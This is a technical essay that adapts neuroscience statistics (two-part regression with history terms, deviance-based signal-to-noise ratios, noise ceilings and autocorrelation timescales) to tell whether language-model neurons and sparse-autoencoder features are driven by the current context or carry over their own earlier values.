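The $c_{i,t}$ are the context covariates and the $\gamma_k$ are the history weights. Least squares gives the same answer as maximum likelihood if the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. The regression should skip the first $K$ tokens of each document so that no lag reaches into the previous document. For an MLP neuron, it makes sense to predict the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, because many of the function's outputs are close to zero.

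SAE features need a different model because they are exactly zero on most tokens. In Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAEs have 16,384 features and about 20 are active at a time, so an average feature is active on one token in about 800. A straight line through such data mostly describes the zeros. Statisticians meet the same problem with daily rainfall, and one solution is a *two-part model*. The first part predicts whether the feature is active, and the second predicts how strongly, using only the tokens where it is:

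$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i c_{i,t} + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \mathbb{1}[y_{t-k}>0]$$

$$\log y_t = \beta'_0 + \sum_i \beta'_i c_{i,t} + \sum_k \gamma'_k\, y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{where } y_t > 0$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the feature is active, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two parts have separate weights, so a researcher can fit them one after the other.

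Suppose the first part, with invented numbers, is $-4 + 3 \times \text{French} + 2 \times \text{active at the previous token}$. In English text, the feature has a 2% chance of switching on. In French, it has a 27% chance of being active if it was inactive one token earlier and a 73% chance if it was active. If the second part has no history weight, the feature's past helps predict whether it is active but not how strongly.

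The perfect-predictor problem will come up often here. If the feature is active on every occurrence of *maison*, the best-fitting weight for that word is infinite. A penalty on large weights keeps the weight finite.

Two-part models with history terms seem to be untested on SAE features. The nearest precedent is an experiment by Luo and colleagues on Pythia-160M and another small open model, Gemma-2-2B. They started from an ordinary SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ of the residual stream and added each feature's activation from $\tau$ tokens earlier:

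$$\hat{x}'_t = \hat{x}_t + \sum_j w_j\, f_{j,\,t-\tau}\, v_j$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's activation, $v_j$ is its direction and $w_j$ is one fitted weight. On held-out text, the earlier activations recovered part of the error that the SAE had left, and they recovered less at longer lags. At a lag of one token most weights were positive. As a control, the researchers took the earlier activations from documents made of unrelated sentences, and the gain disappeared.

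The control shows that the gain depends on the actual preceding text, but it doesn't show that anything carried over, since shared input would produce the same gain. The experiment also predicts the whole residual stream instead of one feature's next value, and it describes the context using only the current token's features.

Luo and colleagues went on to train a new kind of SAE with a memory for each feature:

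$$m_{j,t} = d_j\, m_{j,t-1} + (1-d_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

The value $a_{j,t}$ depends only on the current token's residual stream, and $d_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. For fitting history terms to these features, $a_{j,t}$ is the right value to use. A regression on $m_{j,t}$ would produce a strong history term whatever the language model does, because the SAE itself carries the value forward.

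### Choosing covariates, lags and penalties

Context covariates can be simple labels, such as the token's identity, the language of the passage and whether the token is inside quotation marks. Labels are easy to interpret but leave out a lot. A researcher can instead use the whole input to the unit's layer. For an MLP neuron in a standard transformer, that input (after normalisation) predicts the weighted sum exactly, so the history weights have nothing left to explain. But this follows from the architecture and doesn't show what in the text drives the neuron. SAE features from a lower layer are a reasonable compromise, since they capture much of the context and a person can still interpret them.

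The choice of context terms can matter a lot, as an example from auditory neuroscience shows. Lohse, King and Willmore (2024), in *Subcortical origin of nonlinear sound encoding in auditory cortex*, played random chords to mice and predicted the responses of 616 units in the auditory cortex. One model used the sound itself. Another used the responses of other units in the cortex, thalamus and midbrain at several time lags. On held-out data, the noise-corrected correlation between prediction and response was 0.40 for the sound model and 0.68 for the model using other units. Lohse and colleagues only used units recorded at different times from the target unit, so the predictors shared the sound with the target but not the target's moment-to-moment fluctuations. A history term fitted alongside the sound alone would have had much more unexplained activity to account for than one fitted alongside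 the other units.

Covariates from inside the network may contain information about the unit's own past. In an LSTM, a cell's earlier value affects the other cells in its layer, so using those cells as context terms could hide real carry-over. Lower layers can also contain the unit's past in a model that feeds hidden states back, but not in a standard transformer.

The context covariates need lags too. If they describe only the current token, the unit's previous value will act as a proxy for all the earlier text. For the history terms, the autocorrelation is a poor guide to how many lags to include. Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding optimization reveals long-lasting history dependence in neural spiking activity*, point out that it measures how long past information remains readable, even when that information is redundant. If $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1}$ plus noise, the autocorrelation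 is still 0.35 at a lag of ten, but a regression needs only the first lag. *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces* models neurons with the whole recorded population's spike counts in the previous bin; further bins added too little to justify the extra parameters. For text, where dependence may be longer, averaging over widening windows (lag 1, lags 2–3, lags 4–7 and so on) keeps the number of parameters small. Six such windows cover 63 tokens.

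Neighbouring lags are strongly correlated, so least squares may give them large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. A *ridge* penalty prevents this by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the error. The researcher chooses the multiple by testing on held-out documents. Using a single penalty for all covariates could bias the comparison between context and history. When the context is spread over thousands of covariates and the history over six, the penalty is likely to reduce the context terms' predictive power more, and the history terms will then account for some of the activity that the context terms no longer predict. Separate penalties for the two groups reduce the problem.

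The regression so far also assumes that each history weight is constant. *Time-varying generalized linear models* (Weng, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes fixed weights as a main limitation of ordinary GLMs and reviews versions whose weights change over time. This limitation matters for an LSTM cell because its forget gate changes from token to token. A simple remedy is to add the product of a history term and a context covariate, such as the cell's previous value multiplied by an indicator that is 1 at a closing quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. Devilbiss and colleagues used such products to isolate history effects during the delay.

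### Unique and shared variance

Three regressions are enough to compare context with history: one with the context terms alone, one with the history terms alone and one with both. If they explain shares $R^2_C$, $R^2_H$ and $R^2_{CH}$ of the variance on held-out text, the split is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unique to context} &= R^2_{CH} - R^2_H\\
\text{unique to history} &= R^2_{CH} - R^2_C\\
\text{shared} &= R^2_C + R^2_H - R^2_{CH}
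\end{aligned}$$

History-driven activity corresponds to the part that only the history terms can predict. The shared part is what either group of terms could predict without the other. It is often large in ordinary text because the topic and language stay the same for many tokens.

The shared part can also be negative. For example, a unit might add each input to its previous value, $y_t = y_{t-1} + x_t$, while the input tends to push it back towards zero, with $x_t = -0.5\,y_{t-1}$ plus noise. The input and the history each explain 25% of the variance alone, but together they explain all of it. The shared part is then −50%, and fitting either group alone greatly understates its importance.

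These shares are fractions of the total variance. The next step, an SNR based on deviance, compares each group's contribution with the remaining error.

### How a poorly measured context passes for history

Suppose a unit copies its current input, $y_t = x_t$, and carries nothing over from earlier tokens. The input has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next. The analyst can't measure $x_t$ exactly and records $z_t = x_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is independent noise with variance 1. In a language model the activations are exact, so the noise would come from measuring the covariate, for example with a language detector that misjudges some tokens.

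The analyst fits $y_t = a\,z_t + b\,y_{t-1}$. At the best weights, the error is uncorrelated with both covariates. The variance of $z_t$ is 2, its covariance with $y_{t-1}$ is 0.9 and its covariance with $y_t$ is 1. The covariance of $y_{t-1}$ with $y_t$ is 0.9. This gives two equations:

$$\begin{aligned} 2a + 0.9\,b &= 1\\ 0.9\,a + b &= 0.9 \end{aligned}$$

From the second, $b = 0.9(1-a)$. Substituting this into the first gives $1.19\,a = 0.19$, so

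$$a \approx 0.16, \qquad b \approx 0.76$$

The regression gives the unit's own past almost five times the weight of its true cause.

The shares of variance are just as misleading. Since $y_t$ has variance 1, the share a single covariate explains is its squared covariance with $y_t$ divided by its own variance. That is $1^2/2 = 0.50$ for the measured input and $0.9^2/1 = 0.81$ for the history. Together they explain $a \times 1 + b \times 0.9 \approx 0.84$. So 0.03 is unique to the measured input, 0.34 is unique to history and 0.47 is shared, although the input completely determines the unit.

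This happens because the previous value is an exact copy of a slightly outdated input, while the measurement is a noisy copy of the current one. When the input changes slowly, the outdated copy is the better predictor. With a general lag-one correlation $\rho$ and noise variance $q$, the same steps give

$$b = \frac{\rho\, q}{1-\rho^2+q}$$

so the false history weight needs both noise and slowness, and vanishes if either is zero.

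| Noise variance | Variance explained by the measured input alone | History weight | Variance unique to history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Even a covariate that explains 91% of the variance leaves a history weight of 0.31. More data won't remove it, because an infinite sample would give the same weight.

The usual checks don't catch the mistake either. Assume that the input's autocorrelation keeps falling by the same factor at each lag, reaching 0.81 at lag two. The regression on the measured input alone then leaves errors with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45, a clear sign that something is missing. Adding the history term reduces this to exactly zero, so the wrong model passes the autocorrelation check. Adding earlier values of the measured input would make no difference, because the unit's previous value already contains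 everything they could add.

When context is measured poorly, some of its effect therefore appears in the history weight. One can check for this by improving the context covariates step by step and tracking that weight. If it keeps shrinking, as in the table, it probably reflected context. If it levels off, carry-over becomes more plausible, although the covariates might all be missing the same aspect of context.

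Neuroscientists have seen similar effects. *A model of sensory neural responses* (2015) describes simulated auditory neurons whose overall responsiveness drifted slowly. A GLM that ignored the drift acquired a nearly constant positive offset in its history term, as though every past spike had made the next one a little more likely. When responsiveness didn't drift, a GLM recovered the true history term accurately.

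Earlier researchers had proposed that refractoriness explains why certain retinal cells time their spikes so precisely. In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) added a refractory term to a standard stimulus model. This model reproduced the spike timing when the light varied weakly but not when it varied strongly. Recordings showed that the currents entering the cells were already precise, before any spike. A model of those inputs, in which a suppressive signal follows excitation by about 11 milliseconds, predicted the currents much better. Cui and colleagues still gave the cell's own spiking mechanism a role, but much of the precision came from the stimulus through the circuit.

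### One-step and free-running prediction

All the fits so far use *one-step prediction*, in which the regression receives the unit's actual earlier values at each token. In *free-running prediction*, it receives its own earlier predictions instead, so errors can build up. For a language-model unit, the context covariates still come from the real text.

The noisy-input example shows how far one-step and free-running prediction can differ. The model with history alone predicts $0.9\,y_{t-1}$ and explains 81% of the variance one step ahead. When it starts from a known value and runs on its own predictions, it explains 12% after ten tokens and eventually nothing, because its prediction decays to the average. The model with both terms drops from 84% in one-step prediction to 63% in free-running prediction, under the same assumption about the input's autocorrelation. It still explains more than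 the 50% explained by the measured input alone, because it averages the current measurement with earlier ones. History therefore adds 34 percentage points in one-step prediction but only 13 in free-running prediction. The other 21 points come from the real past values that the analyst fed into the model.

A free-running model can also become unstable. In a linear model with one lag, any history weight above 1 makes values grow without limit. In a GLM with positive history weights, each simulated spike raises the rate, which produces more spikes. According to *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018), simulated activity from fitted GLMs usually reaches unrealistically high firing rates. Arribas, Zhao and Park (2020) explain in *Rescuing neural spike train models from bad MLE* that researchers often miss this because deviance and time rescaling both rely on the observed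 past. They list omitted covariates among the proposed causes of self-exciting history terms, so a runaway simulation may be another sign of poorly measured context.

Arribas and colleagues propose adjusting the model's weights to make its simulated spike trains more like real ones, as scored by a similarity measure, while keeping the likelihood high. They warn against requiring only that the model's one-step and free-running behaviour agree, since a model with no history terms meets that requirement trivially.

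For a sparse feature, the simulation must sample whether the feature is active at each token. With the invented weights above, the simulated feature would be active on half the tokens of a long French passage, in runs averaging 3.7 tokens. If the real feature stays on for 50 tokens at a time, the model is wrong, even if its one-step predictions look good. If the runs match, the history terms are at least an adequate description, but they may not describe carry-over, because a model of shared input can produce the same runs.

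### A proposal to carry over a reduced neuron model

One neuroscientist has proposed using this kind of regression much more widely in AI interpretability. The proposal builds on doctoral work that simulated cortical neurons in detail, each with thousands of parameters, as they responded to a touch on the whiskers of an anaesthetised rat. A systematic search for the simplest adequate description found that three features were enough: where on the neuron the inputs arrive, how recently they arrived and whether the neuron has just fired. The reduced model weights the active inputs by place and time, subtracts a penalty for a recent spike and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The neuroscientist reports that it predicted spikes with 97% accuracy and that seven differently built neuron models reduced to the same basic computation.

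The author suggested choosing one narrow condition in a language model, such as situations where deception would be advantageous, and searching for the few features that predict the model's behaviour in that condition. The author had not tested this on a language model and was unsure how well it would transfer.

The method suits language models in one respect. The simulation gave access to every input to the neuron, as a language model does, so the context was complete and the recent-spike term was unlikely to be credited with the effect of a missing input. But unlike an MLP neuron in a standard transformer, the simulated neurons have a mechanism by which a recent spike affects later activity. If the search selected "recent activity" as a predictor for an MLP neuron, that would point to context missing from the candidate list. Accuracy would also be a poor score for sparse features. If a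 feature is active on one token in 800, a model that always predicts "inactive" is right 99.9% of the time.

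## Turning the fit into signal-to-noise ratios

The share of variance explained is a poor measure of fit for spike data. To compare the effects of a stimulus and of a neuron's own past, neuroscientists can instead use a *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR). It divides the reduction in prediction error due to one group of covariates by the error that remains in the full model. The same calculation works for units in a language model, but "noise" means something different there because the network is deterministic.

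### Why a ratio of variances fails for spikes

Engineers define the SNR as the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, and usually express it in decibels (dB) as $10\log_{10}(\text{SNR})$. The two variances are equal at 0 dB, and the signal's variance is a tenth of the noise's at −10 dB and a hundredth at −20 dB. The definition suits systems that add noise of a fixed size to a signal, such as a voltage on a wire.

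A neuron isn't such a system, because its noise changes whenever its signal does. In a one-millisecond bin it either spikes or doesn't, and if the probability of a spike is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 at 20 spikes per second and 0.0384 at 40. Squared error is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. Suppose a spike occurs in a bin where one model gave it a 2% chance and another gave it 0.1%. The squared errors are 0.960 and 0.998, almost the same, although the first model made the spike twenty times as probable.

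*A Signal-to-Noise Ratio Estimator for Generalized Linear Model Systems* (Czanner, Sarma and colleagues, 2008) describes another problem with the usual ratio, which divides variation into only signal and noise. Refractoriness and bursting also make a neuron's firing fluctuate. These fluctuations aren't part of the signal, but it would be wrong to count them as noise, because the neuron's recent spikes predict them.

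### From sums of squares to deviance

Czanner and colleagues start from ordinary regression, where the SNR is the reduction in squared prediction error from adding a covariate, divided by the error that remains. In the invented series of four English and four French tokens, adding the French covariate reduces the squared error from 102 to 4, so the SNR is 98/4 = 24.5, or 13.9 dB.

To allow for the neuron's history, they include the non-signal covariates in both models. The comparison is then between a model with everything except the signal and a model with everything. For a GLM, they replace the sum of squares with the *deviance*:

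$$D = -2\,\log\frac{L_{\text{fitted}}}{L_{\text{saturated}}}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under a model. The *saturated* model has a parameter for every observation and fits each one exactly, so the deviance measures how far the fitted model falls short of a perfect fit. With normally distributed errors, the deviance is the residual sum of squares divided by the error variance. For Poisson counts $y_t$ with predicted means $\mu_t$, it is

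$$D = 2\sum_t\left[\,y_t\log\frac{y_t}{\mu_t} - (y_t-\mu_t)\right]$$

where the first term is zero if $y_t$ is zero. The spike in the example above adds 5.9 to the deviance of the model that gave it a 2% chance and 11.8 to that of the other.

The SNR is then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{D_{\text{without signal}} - D_{\text{full}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

An SNR of $s$ means that adding the signal removes a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the deviance. At −10 dB that is about 9%, and at −20 dB about 1%.

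### Correcting the bias

This estimate is too high on average when the same data are used to fit and score the models. Extra covariates can't make the fit worse, so even a meaningless signal produces a positive SNR. If the signal has no effect, the drop in deviance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of signal parameters. Ten useless covariates will therefore lower the deviance by about 10 on average. The full model's deviance is also too low, by about its total number of parameters.

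Czanner and colleagues correct both parts of the ratio. If the model without the signal has $p_1$ parameters and the full model has $p$, the corrected estimate is

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{D_{\text{without signal}} - D_{\text{full}} - (p - p_1)}{D_{\text{full}} + p}$$

Suppose the model without the stimulus has a deviance of 1,200 and 5 parameters, and the full model has a deviance of 1,100 and 15 parameters. The uncorrected SNR is 100/1,100 = 0.091, or −10.4 dB. The corrected SNR is (100 − 10)/(1,100 + 15) = 0.081, or −10.9 dB. If the stimulus had lowered the deviance by only 8, the corrected SNR would be slightly negative and have no value in decibels. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the data contain no evidence of a signal.

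Czanner and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with a known SNR. They ran each linear simulation 10,000 times, with 400 observations per run, and each spiking simulation 100 times, with 20 two-second trials per run. Both simulated neurons had a refractory period followed by a raised chance of firing up to 50 milliseconds after a spike, but only one responded to the stimulus.

| Simulation | True SNR | Mean uncorrected estimate | Mean corrected estimate |
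|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no signal | 0 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| Linear, weak signal | 0.0225 | 0.0244 | 0.0227 |
| Linear, stronger signal | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.252 |
| Neuron with history effects only | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| Neuron with history and stimulus effects | 0.0289 | 0.0318 | 0.0292 |

The correction matters most when the signal is weak. For the neuron that ignored the stimulus, the uncorrected estimate was above zero in all 100 simulations, so someone who looked only at the sign would have wrongly concluded each time that it responded.

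When the correction is used on a language model, the residual sum of squares from a linear regression depends on the scale of the unit's values. One must therefore divide it by the estimated error variance before adding or subtracting parameter counts. In the French series, that variance is 4/6, where the 6 is eight observations minus two parameters, and the corrected SNR is 18.25, or 12.6 dB. A ridge penalty also makes the parameter count misleading, because a heavily penalised weight can't fit as much noise as an unpenalised one.

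Held-out text avoids both complications. Czanner and colleagues note that a second, independent dataset would reduce the bias but isn't feasible to collect in many applications. With a language model, getting one only requires more documents. Error in the fitted weights tends to make the held-out estimate slightly low instead of high, but the difference is tiny with millions of tokens and a few hundred weights.

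### Treating the history as the signal

Nothing in the formula requires the signal to be a stimulus. To obtain a *history SNR*, the researcher leaves out the history terms instead and keeps the stimulus in both models:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{history}} = \frac{D_{\text{stimulus only}} - D_{\text{full}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the 15 parameters in the example are a baseline, 4 history weights and 10 stimulus weights, and the stimulus-only model has a deviance of 1,300. Adding the history terms lowers the deviance by 200. After correction, the history SNR is 196/1,115 = 0.176, or −7.5 dB, compared with −10.9 dB for the stimulus. Since both ratios have the same denominator, the 3.4 dB gap means that the history's own contribution is 2.2 times the stimulus's.

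Neither ratio includes the reduction in deviance that the stimulus and the history share. If a model with only a baseline has a deviance of 1,450, adding all the covariates lowers it by 350. Of that, 100 is unique to the stimulus, 200 is unique to the history and 50 is shared. When the shared part is large, both SNRs can be low even though the model predicts well, so the shared part is worth reporting too.

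The signal can also come from inside the brain. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, used the phase of slow electrical waves in anaesthetised monkeys as the signal. In each of four cortical areas, they estimated a probability of at least 98% that the phase predicted spikes better during unconsciousness than during wakefulness. A language-model study could likewise use another unit's activity as the signal.

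### Results from four brain areas

In *Measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of a neuron* (2015), Czanner's group applied the measure to recordings from four experiments. They estimated the uncertainty of each SNR with the *bootstrap*, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data. *Decoding the brain* (Dambrot, 2015) describes the stimuli and tasks.

| Neurons | Stimulus or task | SNR in dB | SNR as a ratio |
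|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea pig auditory cortex | Electrical pulse to the auditory midbrain | −10 to −3 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Rat thalamus | Whisker deflection, eight times a second | −18 to −7 | 0.016 to 0.20 |
| Monkey hippocampus | Learning to associate scenes with locations | −28 to −14 | 0.0016 to 0.040 |
| Human subthalamic nucleus | Hand movement in one of four directions | −29 to −20 | 0.0013 to 0.010 |

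Even the best of these neurons has half as much signal as noise. The order of the rows may reflect the experiments as much as the neurons. A pulse to the midbrain drives the auditory cortex quite directly, while a hippocampal neuron may respond to many things that a scene-and-location task doesn't measure. As Dambrot reports, "noise" in this measure is all the spiking that the stimulus and the neuron's own properties don't explain, so it includes responses to anything the experimenters left out.

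Low values are also partly due to the short time bins. If a neuron alternated slowly between 20 and 40 spikes per second, with Poisson counts and no history effects, a model given the exact rate would have an SNR of −17.9 dB with one-millisecond bins but −5.1 dB with 100-millisecond bins, because individual spikes are much harder to predict than counts. *Signal-independent timescale analysis (SITA) and its application for neural coding* describes a similar effect in a ratio based on spike counts, which grows in proportion to the bin width when bins are short and levels off when they are long. SNRs are therefore comparable only between analyses that use the same bin width. In a language model, each token is a bin, so the same caution applies when comparing models with different tokenisers.

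The 2015 paper also found that a neuron's own spiking history is frequently a better predictor than the stimulus. Some of this must be a real effect of past spikes, since neurons have refractory periods. But the history terms can also stand in for the activity of neighbouring neurons or for an unmeasured stimulus. The sign of the weights helps a little in distinguishing these explanations. An omitted, slowly changing influence could explain positive weights, but not easily the strong suppression in the first few milliseconds.

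### Signal power from repeated presentations

The deviance-based SNR depends on the model, and if the model is poor, real responses to the stimulus count as noise. Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, estimated the size of the stimulus-related response without modeling it, by presenting the same sound many times. They assume that each response is a part $\mu$ that is the same on every presentation, plus noise that averages to zero and is independent between presentations.

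They measure *power*, the average squared deviation of a response from its own mean over time. A single response has an expected power of $P(\mu) + P(\text{noise})$. Averaging $N$ responses leaves $\mu$ unchanged and divides the noise power by $N$. Solving these two equations gives the *signal power*:

$$\hat P(\mu) = \frac{N\,P(\bar r) - \overline{P(r)}}{N-1}$$

where $P(\bar r)$ is the power of the average response and $\overline{P(r)}$ is the average power of the single responses.

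Suppose a neuron's responses to two presentations of a sound, in four time bins, are 0, 4, 2, 6 and 2, 2, 4, 8. Their powers are 5 and 6, which average 5.5. The average response is 1, 3, 3, 7, which has a power of 4.75. The signal power is therefore 2 × 4.75 − 5.5 = 4, and the noise power is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. With two presentations, the signal power equals the covariance between the two responses. *The Essential Complexity of Auditory Receptive Fields* uses this covariance, averaged over pairs of presentations, to compute an SNR, which here would be 4/1.5 = 2.7, or 4.3 dB.

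The signal power sets a *noise ceiling*, the largest share of the variance in a single response that any model of the stimulus could explain. Here it is 4/5.5, or 73%. A model that explains 40% of the variance therefore explains 55% of what is possible.

Sahani and Linden applied this to 205 recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice and rats. The animals heard 60-second sequences of random chords 10 or 20 times each. For the 92 recordings with signal power more than one standard error above zero, they fitted linear models that predicted each response from the tones of the preceding 300 milliseconds.

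To estimate how well the best linear model could do, they scored each fit on both the data used for fitting and held-out data. Fitting to noise makes the first score too high and, by distorting the weights, makes the second too low. The gap grows with the noise, so they plotted both scores against each recording's noise level and extrapolated to zero noise. The linear models captured between 18% and 40% of the signal power on average. Passing their output through a fitted nonlinear curve added only about 3 percentage points. As a check, they ran the analysis on simulated neurons that were almost linear, and it correctly attributed nearly all the signal power to the linear model.

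A deviance-based SNR would have counted the other 60% or more of the signal power as noise. In the small example, a model that captures 40% of the signal power explains 1.6 and leaves 3.9 unexplained, which gives a ratio of 0.41, or −3.9 dB. The repeated presentations gave 4.3 dB for the same neuron.

However, signal power can't separate a direct response to the stimulus from carry-over that the stimulus sets off. If a brief pulse switches a neuron on and the neuron then keeps itself firing, it will do so on every presentation, and all of that firing will count as signal. Carry-over can also count as noise, because spikes that depend on random earlier spikes will differ between presentations.

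### Later corrections for noise

Several groups have since refined the noise correction. Haefner and Cumming, in *An improved estimator of Variance Explained in the presence of noise*, extended Sahani and Linden's formula to account for the number of model parameters and for uncertainty in the noise estimate. They fitted a standard curve to the responses of 109 neurons in monkey visual cortex. On average, the curve explained 82% of the variance before correction and 98% after. A statistical test still rejected the curve for 22 of the neurons, so a high corrected score doesn't mean that a model is exactly right.

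*The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) compares a new estimator with earlier ones. In a simulation with 362 stimuli, four repeats each and an SNR of 0.5, the model predicted the true responses perfectly, so the correct value was 1. The uncorrected squared correlation averaged 0.67, and the new estimator averaged 1.00. Most of the earlier corrections also did well, but two overestimated badly, averaging 0.63 and 1.04 in another test where the true value was 0.5.

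A correction can't make an estimate reliable when the recording has very little signal. For some neurons, Pospisil and Bair's confidence interval spanned the whole range from 0 to 1, and up to about 40% of the neurons in some modern data sets failed even a lenient SNR threshold. Anyone who compares models across neurons should first check which neurons have enough signal for the comparison to be informative.

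### What counts as noise in a language model

Nobody seems to have published deviance-based SNRs for the units of a language model. The same formulas apply, but the results need to be interpreted differently, and the noisy-covariate example shows how misleading the usual interpretation can be.

There, a unit with no carry-over copies an input that the analyst measures with noise. The measured input alone leaves an error of 0.50, the history alone leaves 0.19, and the two together leave 0.16. The SNRs are

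$$\text{SNR}_{\text{history}} = \frac{0.50-0.16}{0.16} \approx 2.1 \quad (3.3\text{ dB}), \qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{input}} = \frac{0.19-0.16}{0.16} \approx 0.19 \quad (-7.2\text{ dB})$$

The history's SNR is eleven times the input's. The results use unrounded errors. The bias correction removes only the effect of fitting chance patterns, so it makes almost no difference. With 10,000 tokens, it would subtract 1 from a numerator of about 21,000.

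With correlation $\rho$ between successive inputs and measurement noise of variance $q$, the general formulas are

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{input}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{q}, \qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{history}} = \frac{\rho^2\,q}{(1-\rho^2)(1+q)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, better measurement reverses the ranking:

| Noise variance in the measured input | Input SNR | History SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.2 dB | 3.3 dB |
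| 0.1 | 2.8 dB | −4.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 12.8 dB | −13.7 dB |

The unit is the same in every row, so these values depend on the analyst's covariates as much as on the unit. The input SNR can rise without limit for a unit in a deterministic network, but for a real neuron it would eventually stop rising because the neuron's own randomness would keep the denominator above zero.

An unrelated covariate can also change the ratio. In the French series, the error left after fitting is 4. Suppose word length accounts for half of that error and is uncorrelated with the language. With word length in both models, the French covariate still reduces the error by 98, but the remaining error is 2, so its SNR rises from 13.9 to 16.9 dB even though the unit's response to French hasn't changed. Reports of a language-model unit's SNR should therefore list the covariates and give the reduction in error as a share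 of the total variance, because adding word length doesn't change that share.

For an SAE feature, each part of the two-part model has its own deviance, so it makes sense to report their SNRs separately. The part that predicts whether the feature is active will often have a low SNR even when the effects are strong. In the invented model from the previous section, a feature's chance of being active in French is 27% if it was inactive one token earlier and 73% if it was active. For a long text that is half French and half English, the SNR is about −7.3 dB for the language and −7.8 dB for the history. Most of the deviance remains because a probability of 27% or 73% leaves a lot of doubt about whether the feature is active at each token.

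A history SNR is easiest to interpret for an MLP neuron in a standard transformer. Carry-over is impossible in such a neuron when the text is fixed, so a researcher can keep improving the context covariates until the history SNR is close to zero.

### Repeating the words after different texts

Signal power needs even more adaptation. In a deterministic network, repeating a text exactly makes the signal power equal to the total power, so the noise power is zero, the noise ceiling is 100%, and computing the SNR means dividing by zero. *Complementary Effects of Adaptation and Gain Control on Sound Encoding* avoids this for neurons by dividing the signal power by the total power instead. For a deterministic unit, that ratio would always be 1, except for an SAE feature that stays at zero throughout the text, where it would still be undefined.

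A more useful repeat presents the same words after different texts, so that the noise power measures how much the unit's response to those words depends on the earlier text. Neuroscientists also have reason to view repeats this way. Asari and Zador (2009) found in *Long-Lasting Context Dependence Constrains Neural Encoding Models in Rodent Auditory Cortex* that the inputs to auditory neurons can depend on sounds from four seconds earlier or more.

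Suppose the responses 0, 4, 2, 6 and 2, 2, 4, 8 are now a unit's values on the same four words after two different openings. The signal power of 4 is the part of the response that the words produce regardless of the opening. The noise power of 1.5 has no random part and comes from the openings and how they change the unit's response to particular words. The ceiling of 73% now applies to a regression that describes only the repeated words, so any covariates for the earlier text have to account for the other 27%.

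The formula ignores any constant difference between openings, because power measures deviations from each response's own mean. If a French opening switches a unit on, raising its activity by 5 on every later word, the two responses might be 0, 4, 2, 6 and 5, 9, 7, 11. The formula then gives a signal power of 5 and a noise power of zero, as though the opening had no effect. The researcher should therefore also compare the means of the two responses, which are 3 and 8 here.

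The formula also assumes that the noise is independent between repeats, so the openings should come from unrelated documents. If they all came from French novels, the effects they had in common would count as part of the response to the repeated words.

Testing whether the earlier text acted through the unit's own earlier value requires changing that value directly. The noise power doesn't show this, even with well-chosen openings.

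## Changing the earlier text or the unit's earlier value

Recordings show how slowly a unit's activity changes, but rarely why. A researcher can measure how much the unit depends on anything earlier by replacing the earlier text and keeping the current words. The researcher can measure carry-over, the effect of the unit's earlier value on its later activity, by changing the unit's value at one token and keeping all the text.

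### Timescales from autocorrelation

The usual passive measure in neuroscience is the *intrinsic timescale*. Researchers compute the autocorrelation $C(k)$ of a neuron's activity at a series of lags $k$ and fit an exponential, $C(k) = e^{-k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the timescale. Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity*, justify the exponential with a simple model. Each active neuron activates $m$ others on average at the next step, and outside input activates another $h$. If $A_t$ neurons are active now, the expected number at the next step is

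$$\langle A_{t+1} \mid A_t \rangle = m A_t + h$$

After $k$ steps, a fraction $m^k$ of any deviation from the average remains. If the outside input is uncorrelated over time, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is also $m^k$, and the timescale is $-1/\ln m$ steps. In a simulation with $m = 0.98$, the true timescale was 49.5 steps, and the toolbox recovered it from 5% of the events. Missing most of the neurons lowers the autocorrelation at every lag by the same factor, so its rate of decay doesn't change.

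Spitzner and colleagues interpret the timescale as how long a disturbance reverberates in the network, and they treat the single neuron as a readout of the activity around it. "Intrinsic" therefore refers to the network, and a long timescale is not evidence that the neuron would keep itself active.

Timescales are short in sensory areas of the cortex, longer in association areas and longest in prefrontal areas, according to *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention and reflect spatial connectivity*. But neurons within an area vary widely. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes a study that fitted an exponential to each neuron's autocorrelation, using activity from the second before a macaque began to make a choice. Many neurons had short timescales even in the anterior cingulate cortex, the slowest area in earlier work.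 *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* reports autocorrelations of many shapes across 27,960 neurons in 223 regions of the mouse brain, and a single exponential doesn't fit them all.

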